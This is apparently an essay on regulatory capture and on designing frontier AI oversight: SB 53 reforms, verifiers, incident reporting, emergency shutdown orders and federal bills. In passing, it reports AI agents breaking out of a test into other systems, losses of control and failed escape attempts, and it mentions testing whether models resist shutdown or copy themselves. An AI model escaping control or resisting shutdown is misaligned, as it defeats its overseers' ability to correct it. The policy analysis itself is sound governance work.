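Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and commentators diagnose capture too readily. Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from who gained by it, but almost every rule benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss would require three kinds of evidence:

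- An account of the public interest that critics could test and reject.
- A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

They think airline licensing comes closest to meeting this standard in the United States, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

Capture is also a matter of degree. Under weak capture, a regulation helps the public less than it should but is still better than nothing, while under strong capture the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or replaced. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when companies get rules or enforcement weakened, rather than using the rules to keep rivals out.

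An honest regulator can also make bad decisions because it depends on the industry for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts at the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the answer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that capture need not involve corruption. Hiring engineers and running independent tests would help a regulator that lacks information, but may achieve little if its leaders don't want to act on the results.

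### Examiners inside the bank

American supervisors keep examiners permanently inside large banks. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, says there are dozens at regional banks and hundreds at the largest. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises the biggest national banks, once planned to move hundreds of examiners out of the banks' offices to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Joseph Otting, a former banker, cancelled the plan in his second week as head of the agency, American Banker reported.

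His predecessor, Keith Noreika, had represented banks as a lawyer and dismissed the worry about capture, recalling that bank staff weren't allowed to eat lunch with the examiners. But a confidential study that the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 differed from his account, according to National Mortgage News' *New OCC head scraps plan to move big-bank examiners off-site*. To guard against capture, the OCC also moves lead examiners to a different bank every five years and has different staff review their findings before the bank receives the final conclusions (GAO (2019)).

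Examiners seem to learn more about a bank when they are physically close to it. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues studied 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies in *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (2026). They predicted each company's confidential rating from its past ratings, finances and market data, then measured how far the examiner's actual rating differed from the prediction. The differences were larger when examiners visited in person or worked nearby. The effect of a visit was modest, about 12% of the average difference, and came mainly from privately held banks, which outsiders know least about.

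A rating one grade tougher than predicted led a bank to cut its assets by 5.9% and hold more capital. Some of the differences arose because certain examiners were consistently harsher than others, not because they had better information. Banks with unexpectedly lenient ratings later had more bad loans. Outsiders know little about frontier developers' internal models, just as they know little about the privately held banks, so a resident examiner could probably learn a great deal at a developer.

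### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can have the information they need and still not act on it. Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion in assets between 2019 and 2021. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its own review, supervisors noted weaknesses in how the bank managed the risk of rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating when it failed. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve (2023) reported that the bank had 31 unaddressed supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks.

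The review attributes the delay partly to a habit of gathering more evidence and waiting for everyone to agree. The bank had received good ratings when it was smaller, which made it harder for a new team to downgrade it. Supervisors were also under pressure to reduce the burden on banks. From 2016 to 2022, the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Plans Broad Revamp of Bank Oversight After SVB Failure* (2023).

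This looks like corrosive capture, but the review doesn't prove it. Standards weakened, and this harmed the public when the bank failed. However, the Fed attributes the change to a 2018 law and its own policy choices, without showing how much the banks were responsible for either.

By contrast, Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues in *Modernizing Financial Regulation* (2026) that dozens of outstanding warnings did not amount to effective supervision, and that examiners should concentrate on risks that could cause a bank to fail. The Fed has also started letting banks certify their own compliance on some matters, and Bowman has moved to cut regulatory staff by about 30% (Fortune, 2025). In March 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm to review Silicon Valley Bank's failure again (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed commissions independent review of Silicon Valley Bank failure*,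 2026).

Bowman is right that 31 warnings didn't save the bank. But interest-rate risk is the kind she wants examiners to concentrate on, and they had noticed it three years in a row. Issuing fewer warnings would help only if supervisors acted faster on the ones that remained, and acting faster will be harder with fewer staff.

Frontier developers can outgrow their supervision in the same way. SB 53 bases its revenue test on the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in February 2027 won't count as a large developer until January 2028. A company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2026 could be many times larger by then. Embedded assessors could tell officials what is happening inside such a company, but somebody would still have to decide to act before the evidence was complete.

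### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on aircraft makers to do some of its work. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a group of Boeing employees represents the FAA and can perform tasks such as issuing certificates for new aircraft. The FAA describes the group as independent, but Boeing pays its members. Delegation saves money and draws on the people who know the aircraft best.

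Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An investigation by majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). In one case, a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency, Business Jet Traveler reported. The committee also condemned Boeing for withholding safety information that the company had no legal duty to share.

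In this case the FAA lacked information. It had people inside Boeing, but they didn't always tell it what they knew. The committee also found conflicts of interest between Boeing and the FAA, so the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information may not be the whole explanation. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf.

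The FAA also took some work back. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them again, but only in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency compared eight months of results, found them similar, and returned the task fully to Boeing on July 20, 2026, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

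Sharing the work let the FAA compare its own inspectors with Boeing's on the same production lines. But Boeing's inspectors knew the agency was watching, so the results can't show how careful they will be once the comparison ends. The restored authority is also limited to individual aircraft leaving the factory, according to Airways, and doesn't cover approval of the design, which is where the 737 MAX went wrong.

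Boeing is one of only two major makers of large passenger jets, and the United States could hardly let it close. The FAA still grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, though only after the second crash, and for years it didn't let Boeing issue the planes' airworthiness certificates itself. A regulator can therefore punish a company the country depends on, if the law lets it stop one product or withdraw one privilege. The American state AI laws give officials no comparable privilege to withdraw, because developers don't need permission to release a model.

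### California's stake in the industry

California regulates companies that have helped repair its budget. According to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times, the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total. Half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Times reports that this money helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Investment raises tax revenue indirectly, by paying for salaries and increasing the value of shares, both of which the state taxes.

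Evidence from banking suggests that a local regulator can go easy on companies for this reason. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used a rule that has federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule, so neither group could choose the healthier banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, and states with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures. Local unemployment was the main explanation for the leniency, though shortages of money and skilled staff also contributed. The study found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks.

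California sued OpenAI anyway, which is good evidence that the state's interest in the industry doesn't always protect a company. But the state's finances were strong at the time, and the lawsuit aims to change how OpenAI tests models, not to drive it out of business. If the pattern seen in banking holds, a harder test would come during a recession, when an order to stop training might eliminate jobs and bring back the deficit.

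California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also had some leverage over OpenAI. The company began as a charity, and the Attorney General oversees charitable assets, so Bonta had a say in its 2025 restructuring. He used it to obtain the binding agreement that requires OpenAI to keep its safety committee. OpenAI also promised to stay in California.

The agreement gave the state a safety commitment that OpenAI can't drop just by publishing a new framework, which SB 53 doesn't provide. If the company broke it, the state could rely on the agreement as well as on general law. But Bonta could bargain only because OpenAI wanted his clearance, and he has no such leverage over a developer that was never a charity. The promise to stay also shows how a safety negotiation can turn to jobs and taxes, and an official may accept weaker safeguards in return for keeping the headquarters.

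### Who gains when a company asks for stricter rules?

OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 can be read in two ways. In the public-interest reading, developers want to take precautions but would lose ground to rivals if they did so alone, and a law would bind those rivals too. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes an interview in which a Google DeepMind employee said only the leading companies were in a position to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so voluntarily.

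The other reading is that OpenAI wants rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, said the cost of staff, monitoring and internal reviews could become a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI warned Governor Newsom in 2025 that large companies can absorb compliance costs but early-stage teams often can't.

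Kimura added that the safeguards might also be necessary, and both can be true of the same rule. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point about drug approval and banking, as summarized in Conversable Economist (2022). Requiring companies to prove that a drug is safe protects patients, but large manufacturers can pay for the trials more easily than small ones.

The current state laws would do little to protect large AI companies from competition, because they exempt smaller companies from most duties. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a developer that has just passed the $500 million threshold, and about 0.015% for one with revenue of $68 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualized. A startup well below the threshold pays very little. The burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a company that has just crossed the threshold, so the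 laws may discourage some growth, but they don't keep new companies out of the market. Requiring a licence to train or release models would be much closer to the airline licensing that Stigler criticized.

Evidence about what a company does, and about what happens after a rule takes effect, could help separate the two readings.

| Evidence | Suggests concern for safety | Suggests an attempt to exclude rivals |
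|---|---|---|
| If the bill fails | The company takes the precautions anyway | It drops them |
| Rules aimed at the largest developers | It supports them, even when they cost it more than its rivals | It opposes them while supporting costs that fall on everyone |
| Small developers | It accepts exemptions for low-risk models | It wants to remove exemptions without evidence of danger |
| After the rule takes effect | Dangerous conduct falls and new developers keep entering | Fewer developers enter and conduct hardly changes |
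| Internal documents | Staff discuss preventing accidents | Staff discuss raising rivals' costs |

The evidence on OpenAI is mixed so far. The Next Web reports that OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois laws after opposing California's, but hasn't said whether it will monitor models during training if its amendments fail. Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days before OpenAI made its request, so the idea did not come only from a dominant developer. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some of the companies now asking for regulation tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

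There is a stronger case that the industry weakened SB 53 before it passed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) links the changes to lobbying by technology companies, which largely meets the second and third parts of Carpenter and Moss's test. The first part is more disputable because some of the changes have a reasonable defence, though the narrower definition of a reportable incident is harder to defend after the July break-in. But the act created duties that didn't exist before, so this would be weak capture at most.

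### Companies that leave, stay small or work abroad

A company can also pressure a regulator by threatening to move. Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' decisions to enter or relocate to a state were related to how lenient its supervisors were. A developer would gain less from leaving California, because the New York and EU laws apply wherever it is based, and SB 53 has no exemption for companies with headquarters elsewhere. A developer would have to give up a large share of its customers to escape all these laws.

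The threat to move could still influence legislators, because California would lose income tax if a developer moved its staff to Texas, even if SB 53 continued to apply. States have less room to compete by offering weaker rules as long as the rules in California, New York and Illinois are similar. Any of these three could still compete through enforcement, since a strict law can be as attractive to developers as a lenient one if the Attorney General never opens a case.

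The European Commission supervises every company's general-purpose models, so companies can't choose a friendly national regulator, as critics accused them of doing with Ireland on data protection. The Commission also doesn't depend on tax from any one company's headquarters. But it is more exposed to pressure from the US government, which can threaten tariffs on European industries unrelated to AI.

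Supervising a few companies also leaves out developers that are small, foreign or both. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that open-source models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the leading closed ones. He concludes that defenders will need much better models, which OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling. Even so, the short gap is a problem for regulators. If a leading developer's model can break into hospital networks in January and a freely available model can do the same in August, supervising the leading developer gives hospitals seven months to prepare.

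After that, precautions at the leading companies can't stop someone from downloading the other model. Its developer may have no office or bank account in the United States from which a state could collect a penalty. If all the developer's models are below the compute threshold, the American frontier laws don't apply to it. A regulator may not hear of such a model until it appears online, even if it knows its dozen companies well.

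## Which design changes answer which failures?

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* proposes remedies for most of the weaknesses that SB 53 showed in its first year. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. Governor Newsom released it on November 18, 2026, according to Random Lengths News.

These are only recommendations. No state bill had followed by early December, because legislators couldn't propose one until they returned to Sacramento on December 7, CalMatters reported. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

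All but the last of the following proposals come from the California report.

| Failure | Proposed change | New work for officials |
|---|---|---|
| Developers needn't report a loss of control that injures nobody | Wider incident reporting, within 48 hours | Sorting many more reports |
| A company can write a vague framework and follow it | Baseline standards set by the state | Writing standards and keeping them current |
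| Developers choose and pay their evaluators | Licensed verifiers, perhaps assigned by the state | Licensing verifiers and checking their work |
| A small penalty doesn't stop a dangerous practice | Emergency shutdown orders | Judging evidence within hours and defending the order in court |
| Companies use their strongest models internally before outsiders can test them | Limits on using AI to build AI | Measuring how much of the research AI does |
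| Whistleblower protection leaves out contractors | Protection for contractors and former employees | Investigating more complaints |
| Definitions stay fixed until legislators vote | Rules that an agency can update | Consulting the public and answering legal challenges |

### More incident reports, sooner

A wider definition of "critical safety incident" would close the gap that let OpenAI treat the July break-in as unreportable. The change could be as simple as the one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that lists loss of control as a critical safety incident without requiring an injury (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

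A reporting law can also easily define incidents too narrowly. The break-in prompted two members of Congress to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed it. The bill's reporting duty covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have required OpenAI to report it.

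California's report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. OpenAI acknowledged its role on July 21, so its incident report would have been due July 23 at the latest instead of August 5. That would have given officials nearly two more weeks to warn other companies, but it wouldn't have stopped the attack, which was already over.

Reports written within two days will contain mistakes. METR's investigators misunderstood a term in the agents' messages until their third visit to OpenAI. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, deals with this by requiring a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. California could require reports in similar stages, so that companies don't hold back a warning while they check the details.

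More reports would take more staff time to assess. Suppose ten developers each report 80 incidents a year, about the number of losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to the Attorney General. If each of the 800 reports takes half a day to assess, and one in 20 needs a two-week investigation, the work would occupy about four full-time staff. California can afford that, but only if those staff can tell harmless incidents from serious ones.

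The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* treats this sorting, or triage, as a choice the state should make early. The choice also affects what companies report. If the state responds to an agent's failed escape the same way it responds to an agent breaking into a hospital, companies will have a reason to stop looking for failed escapes. A sensible system would prioritize incidents that reach other people's computers and study the rest mainly for patterns across companies.

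### How much should a framework have to say?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act before they understand a risk may lock in rules that don't work, but the harm may occur while they wait. The paper presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable defence of flexible frameworks, but it depends on companies supplying evidence that officials can compare, and officials learn very little from a framework that promises "appropriate testing".

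The California report proposes that the state set baseline requirements for every large developer during training, development and deployment. A company's framework could add to these requirements but not weaken them. This proposal addresses symbolic compliance more directly than any other in the report, because developers would no longer write all of the rules they have to follow.

The main evidence about the burden comes from Europe, where the standards for high-risk AI were so late that legislators postponed the duties that depended on them. California wants its standards to refer to national and international ones, which would save work but could cause the same delays. The state could avoid some of the delay by starting with requirements that officials can write now, such as who does the testing, how much access they get and what they must record. A rule that sets exactly how much help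 with a weapon is too much would need better tests than anyone has, and it might be out of date within a year.

Which companies a law covers matters as much as how detailed its requirements are. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Large developers also need an outside check that they follow their own frameworks. For very large developers, a licensed verifier must judge whether the framework is good enough (Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*). To count as very large, a company must have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years (Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*).

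Tiers let a regulator focus on the companies that probably have the most dangerous models. But a test that requires both high revenue and high spending could leave out a newcomer with rich investors. A developer that had spent $12 billion and earned $3 billion might have a model as capable as the leaders', yet nobody would have to judge whether its precautions were adequate. Requiring only one of the two would fix this.

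### Private verifiers and the race to be lenient

California already has laws to register AI auditors and set standards for them, but these laws don't require developers to use an auditor. The November report would make this mandatory. The state would license verifiers, who would turn its standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or technical expertise.

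The idea resembles a "regulatory market", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed for AI. Hadfield also advised on the California report. In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of some risk, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to control the risk, and the government checks their results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

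Private regulators are attractive because they can pay enough to hire technical experts and can change their methods without waiting for a new rule. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in a statement endorsing the FRONTIER Act that writing perfect rules and leaving them unchanged won't work (statement reproduced by Capitol Releases).

The danger is that private regulators will compete by being lenient. Suppose a verifier with a licence worth $30 million could win three more clients by asking easier questions, and each client brings $2 million a year in profit. Leniency would then earn it an extra $6 million a year. If leniency carries a 10% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is only $3 million, so being lenient is profitable. At 25%, the expected loss rises to $7.5 million, which is more than the gain. So the market works only if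 the government is good at catching bad verifiers, and that takes much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

Hadfield and Clark give government the job of overseeing the verifiers, but this is hard when disasters are rare. A lenient verifier and a strict one may both go ten years without a catastrophe among their clients, so officials would have to repeat some of the verifiers' tests instead of waiting for outcomes.

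Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are a warning. Sellers of mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and financial regulations relied on the ratings. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

California's report suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to AI companies, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, who became much more accurate. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Having the state assign auditors would remove most of that pressure, but also some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value. The state could restore competition by giving more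 work to verifiers whose findings others can reproduce.

The state also needs enough verifiers to assign. If a dozen developers each release three important models a year, and a team needs three months to assess each one, the state would need nine teams working all year. With five teams, 16 of the 36 models would go unassessed or wait until the next year. Officials facing a shortage would be under pressure to license weak verifiers or delay launches. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office study the supply of verifiers every year, which would reveal a shortage but not increase the supply.

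Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do the checking first and gradually hand it over to private verifiers if a healthy market for them develops. That order is better because a market with about a dozen customers may never support many competing verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts only about five frontier labs in the United States debate and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent at that scale. The assessors would still need competitive pay, which New York and Illinois could fund from the fees they charge developers.

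### Emergency shutdown orders

Under SB 53, a developer can pay a fine and carry on. The California report would let officials order a developer to stop a model if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would have to obey at once, but could challenge the order and ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and cancel the order once the danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened.

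The power is for cases where a company can't or won't contain the problem itself. Its main effect may be on companies that never receive an order, because knowing that the state can step in gives them more reason to contain problems before it does.

Much depends on what "compelling evidence" means. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a model is about to cause $10 billion in damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. If the model earns $5 billion a year, ordering a three-day shutdown costs the developer about $41 million in sales, and the order is worthwhile even if customers lose ten times that. But nine out of ten such orders would prove unnecessary. If a court read "compelling" to mean more likely than not, officials couldn't issue any of them.

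There is little direct evidence that officials would use the power in time. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash, and bank supervisors watched Silicon Valley Bank's problems for years before it failed. The Office of Emergency Services would need someone with the authority and technical skill to decide at short notice, even on a Sunday night, and its present role doesn't require such a person.

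Stopping a model is also difficult. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would have to plan with their cloud providers how to halt training, disable agents and restrict access. Independent experts would regularly test those plans, partly to see whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The California report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to stop, so the power to shut models down wouldn't work on an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded.

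The penalty for disobeying an emergency order has to exceed the value of keeping the model running. A model that earns $5 billion a year brings in about $14 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying such an order, which is more than the model earns, while SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far less.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

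The report's most unusual proposal addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors with little or no human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit the practice if it threatened a catastrophe. These rules would cover work inside the companies before outsiders have a released model to test.

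Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that an outline for legislation by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop the next one. For a developer that finishes a new model every four months, a 90-day wait would leave about one month to use its newest model for research before the next one arrived, and a 60-day wait would leave about two.

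Nobody has tried either rule, so there is no evidence of how well they would work. The waiting period looks easier to enforce, since an inspector could compare the date a company finished a model with the logs of its research computers. A limit on computing power would require officials to decide what counts as automated research. If an engineer asks a model to write a program, then uses the program to train another model, the company could reasonably call that human research done with a good tool.

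The limit would also bind only companies the law can reach. Safety researchers told Common Dreams that Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would be even harder to enforce, because officials would need to recognize a superintelligent system before a company had finished it.

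### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three broad proposals that overlap with California's. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, announced the SAFE AI Act, which is still only an outline. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares both with the third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is revising.

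| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | House bill since July 2026; revised text not yet published | Senate bill since December 2026 | Outline since November 2026 |
| Who enforces | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Main powers | License verifiers; suspend development in an emergency; seek civil or criminal penalties | Approve advanced models before release | Put evaluators inside companies; limit how fast capabilities grow; issue emergency orders; impose civil penalties |
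| Stronger state laws | Blocked in the July bill; kept in the planned revision | Kept | Kept |
| Time before it takes effect | Three main sets of rules due within 180 days | Depends on having evaluators ready to review models | 18 months for most measures |

The FRONTIER Act would require the least work from a new regulator, because private verifiers would do most of the checking. Its rules would specify what a framework must contain, but Transformer notes that the revision sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, and would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to. If Congress passed both on July 1, 2027, the FRONTIER Act's rules would be due that December, while most of the SAFE AI Act would start in January 2029. The slower timetable is more realistic for a regulator that has to hire evaluators, but several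 generations of models would appear in the meantime.

Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is the strongest power and the easiest to undermine by underfunding the reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology said of a similar OpenAI plan that the approval requirement binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the federal testing centre. The rule for late reviews is therefore crucial. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a rival bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and let the developer release it if the government missed the deadline. Under that rule, an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through, but if approval were always required, it would hold up safe ones.

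The technology industry would prefer one national rulebook. The trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The argument for a single rulebook is weaker for frontier safety because the three state laws are so similar. It would be stronger if California adopted its report and other states didn't.

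None of this is close to becoming federal law, and California could have a new law in force before Congress does. Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with him in September. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

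### Can anyone carry these proposals out?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), by Neel Guha and co-authors, argues that four popular tools for regulating AI each face limits of feasibility. Two of the co-authors, Christie Lawrence and Daniel Ho, had earlier found that federal agencies couldn't show they had followed most of their own AI directives.

Disclosure is the lightest of the four tools, but a government that can't check what companies disclose may learn little from it. Registration requires a workable definition of what to register. Licensing needs an agreed test of whether a system is safe enough, and it can protect established companies from new ones. Auditing needs standards and independent auditors, and AI had few of either in 2024. Guha and co-authors also warned that a tool may not match the harm it is meant to prevent, and that aims such as privacy and fairness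 can conflict.

The frontier laws avoid part of the definition problem by covering only models above a compute threshold, but broader proposals still face it. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants AI companies to obtain a federal charter, with Congress itself approving charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. Her framework doesn't define "AI company" (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026)), so a bank that builds its own fraud detector might need a charter.

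By this reasoning, wider incident reporting is the most feasible of California's proposals, because companies already have the logs and some have published incidents voluntarily. Protecting contractors who report concerns is also simple, since it mostly extends existing rules. Licensed verifiers and baseline standards need people and methods that are still scarce. If legislators gave all the proposals the same starting date, the unready ones could delay the rest, as happened with the EU's high-risk rules. They could instead start wider incident reporting in 2028 and make verification mandatory once enough verifiers had been tested and passed.

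### Rules that can change without a new law

Whatever legislators choose will need updating. SB 53 gives no agency the power to change its definitions, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented as making the law responsive. Legislators could instead delegate, setting the aim and letting an agency fill in and revise the details. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, for example, would leave safety standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

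Delegation lets people with technical knowledge respond to a new danger in months, but it isn't always fast. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary rulemaking often moves more slowly than the technology. A law that leaves everything to later rules may also have no effect until someone writes them.

Critics object that delegation weakens legislators' control over the law and lets them avoid hard decisions. It also makes the law less predictable. If a company began a six-month training run just below the threshold and the agency lowered the threshold in the third month, the company would have duties it hadn't planned for. American courts have also become less accepting of broad delegation. After the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute,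 so Congress has to state clearly what an agency may change.

Legislators can limit these problems without deciding every detail themselves. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk, but either the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change by objecting within three months, a period they can double. The FRONTIER Act instead restricts its new regulator's rules to listed subjects.

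California could let the Department of Technology lower the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to as low as 10²⁵, with six months' notice and only for training that starts afterwards. Legislators could still overrule the department by statute, but an outdated threshold would no longer stay in force just because they hadn't found time to vote on it.
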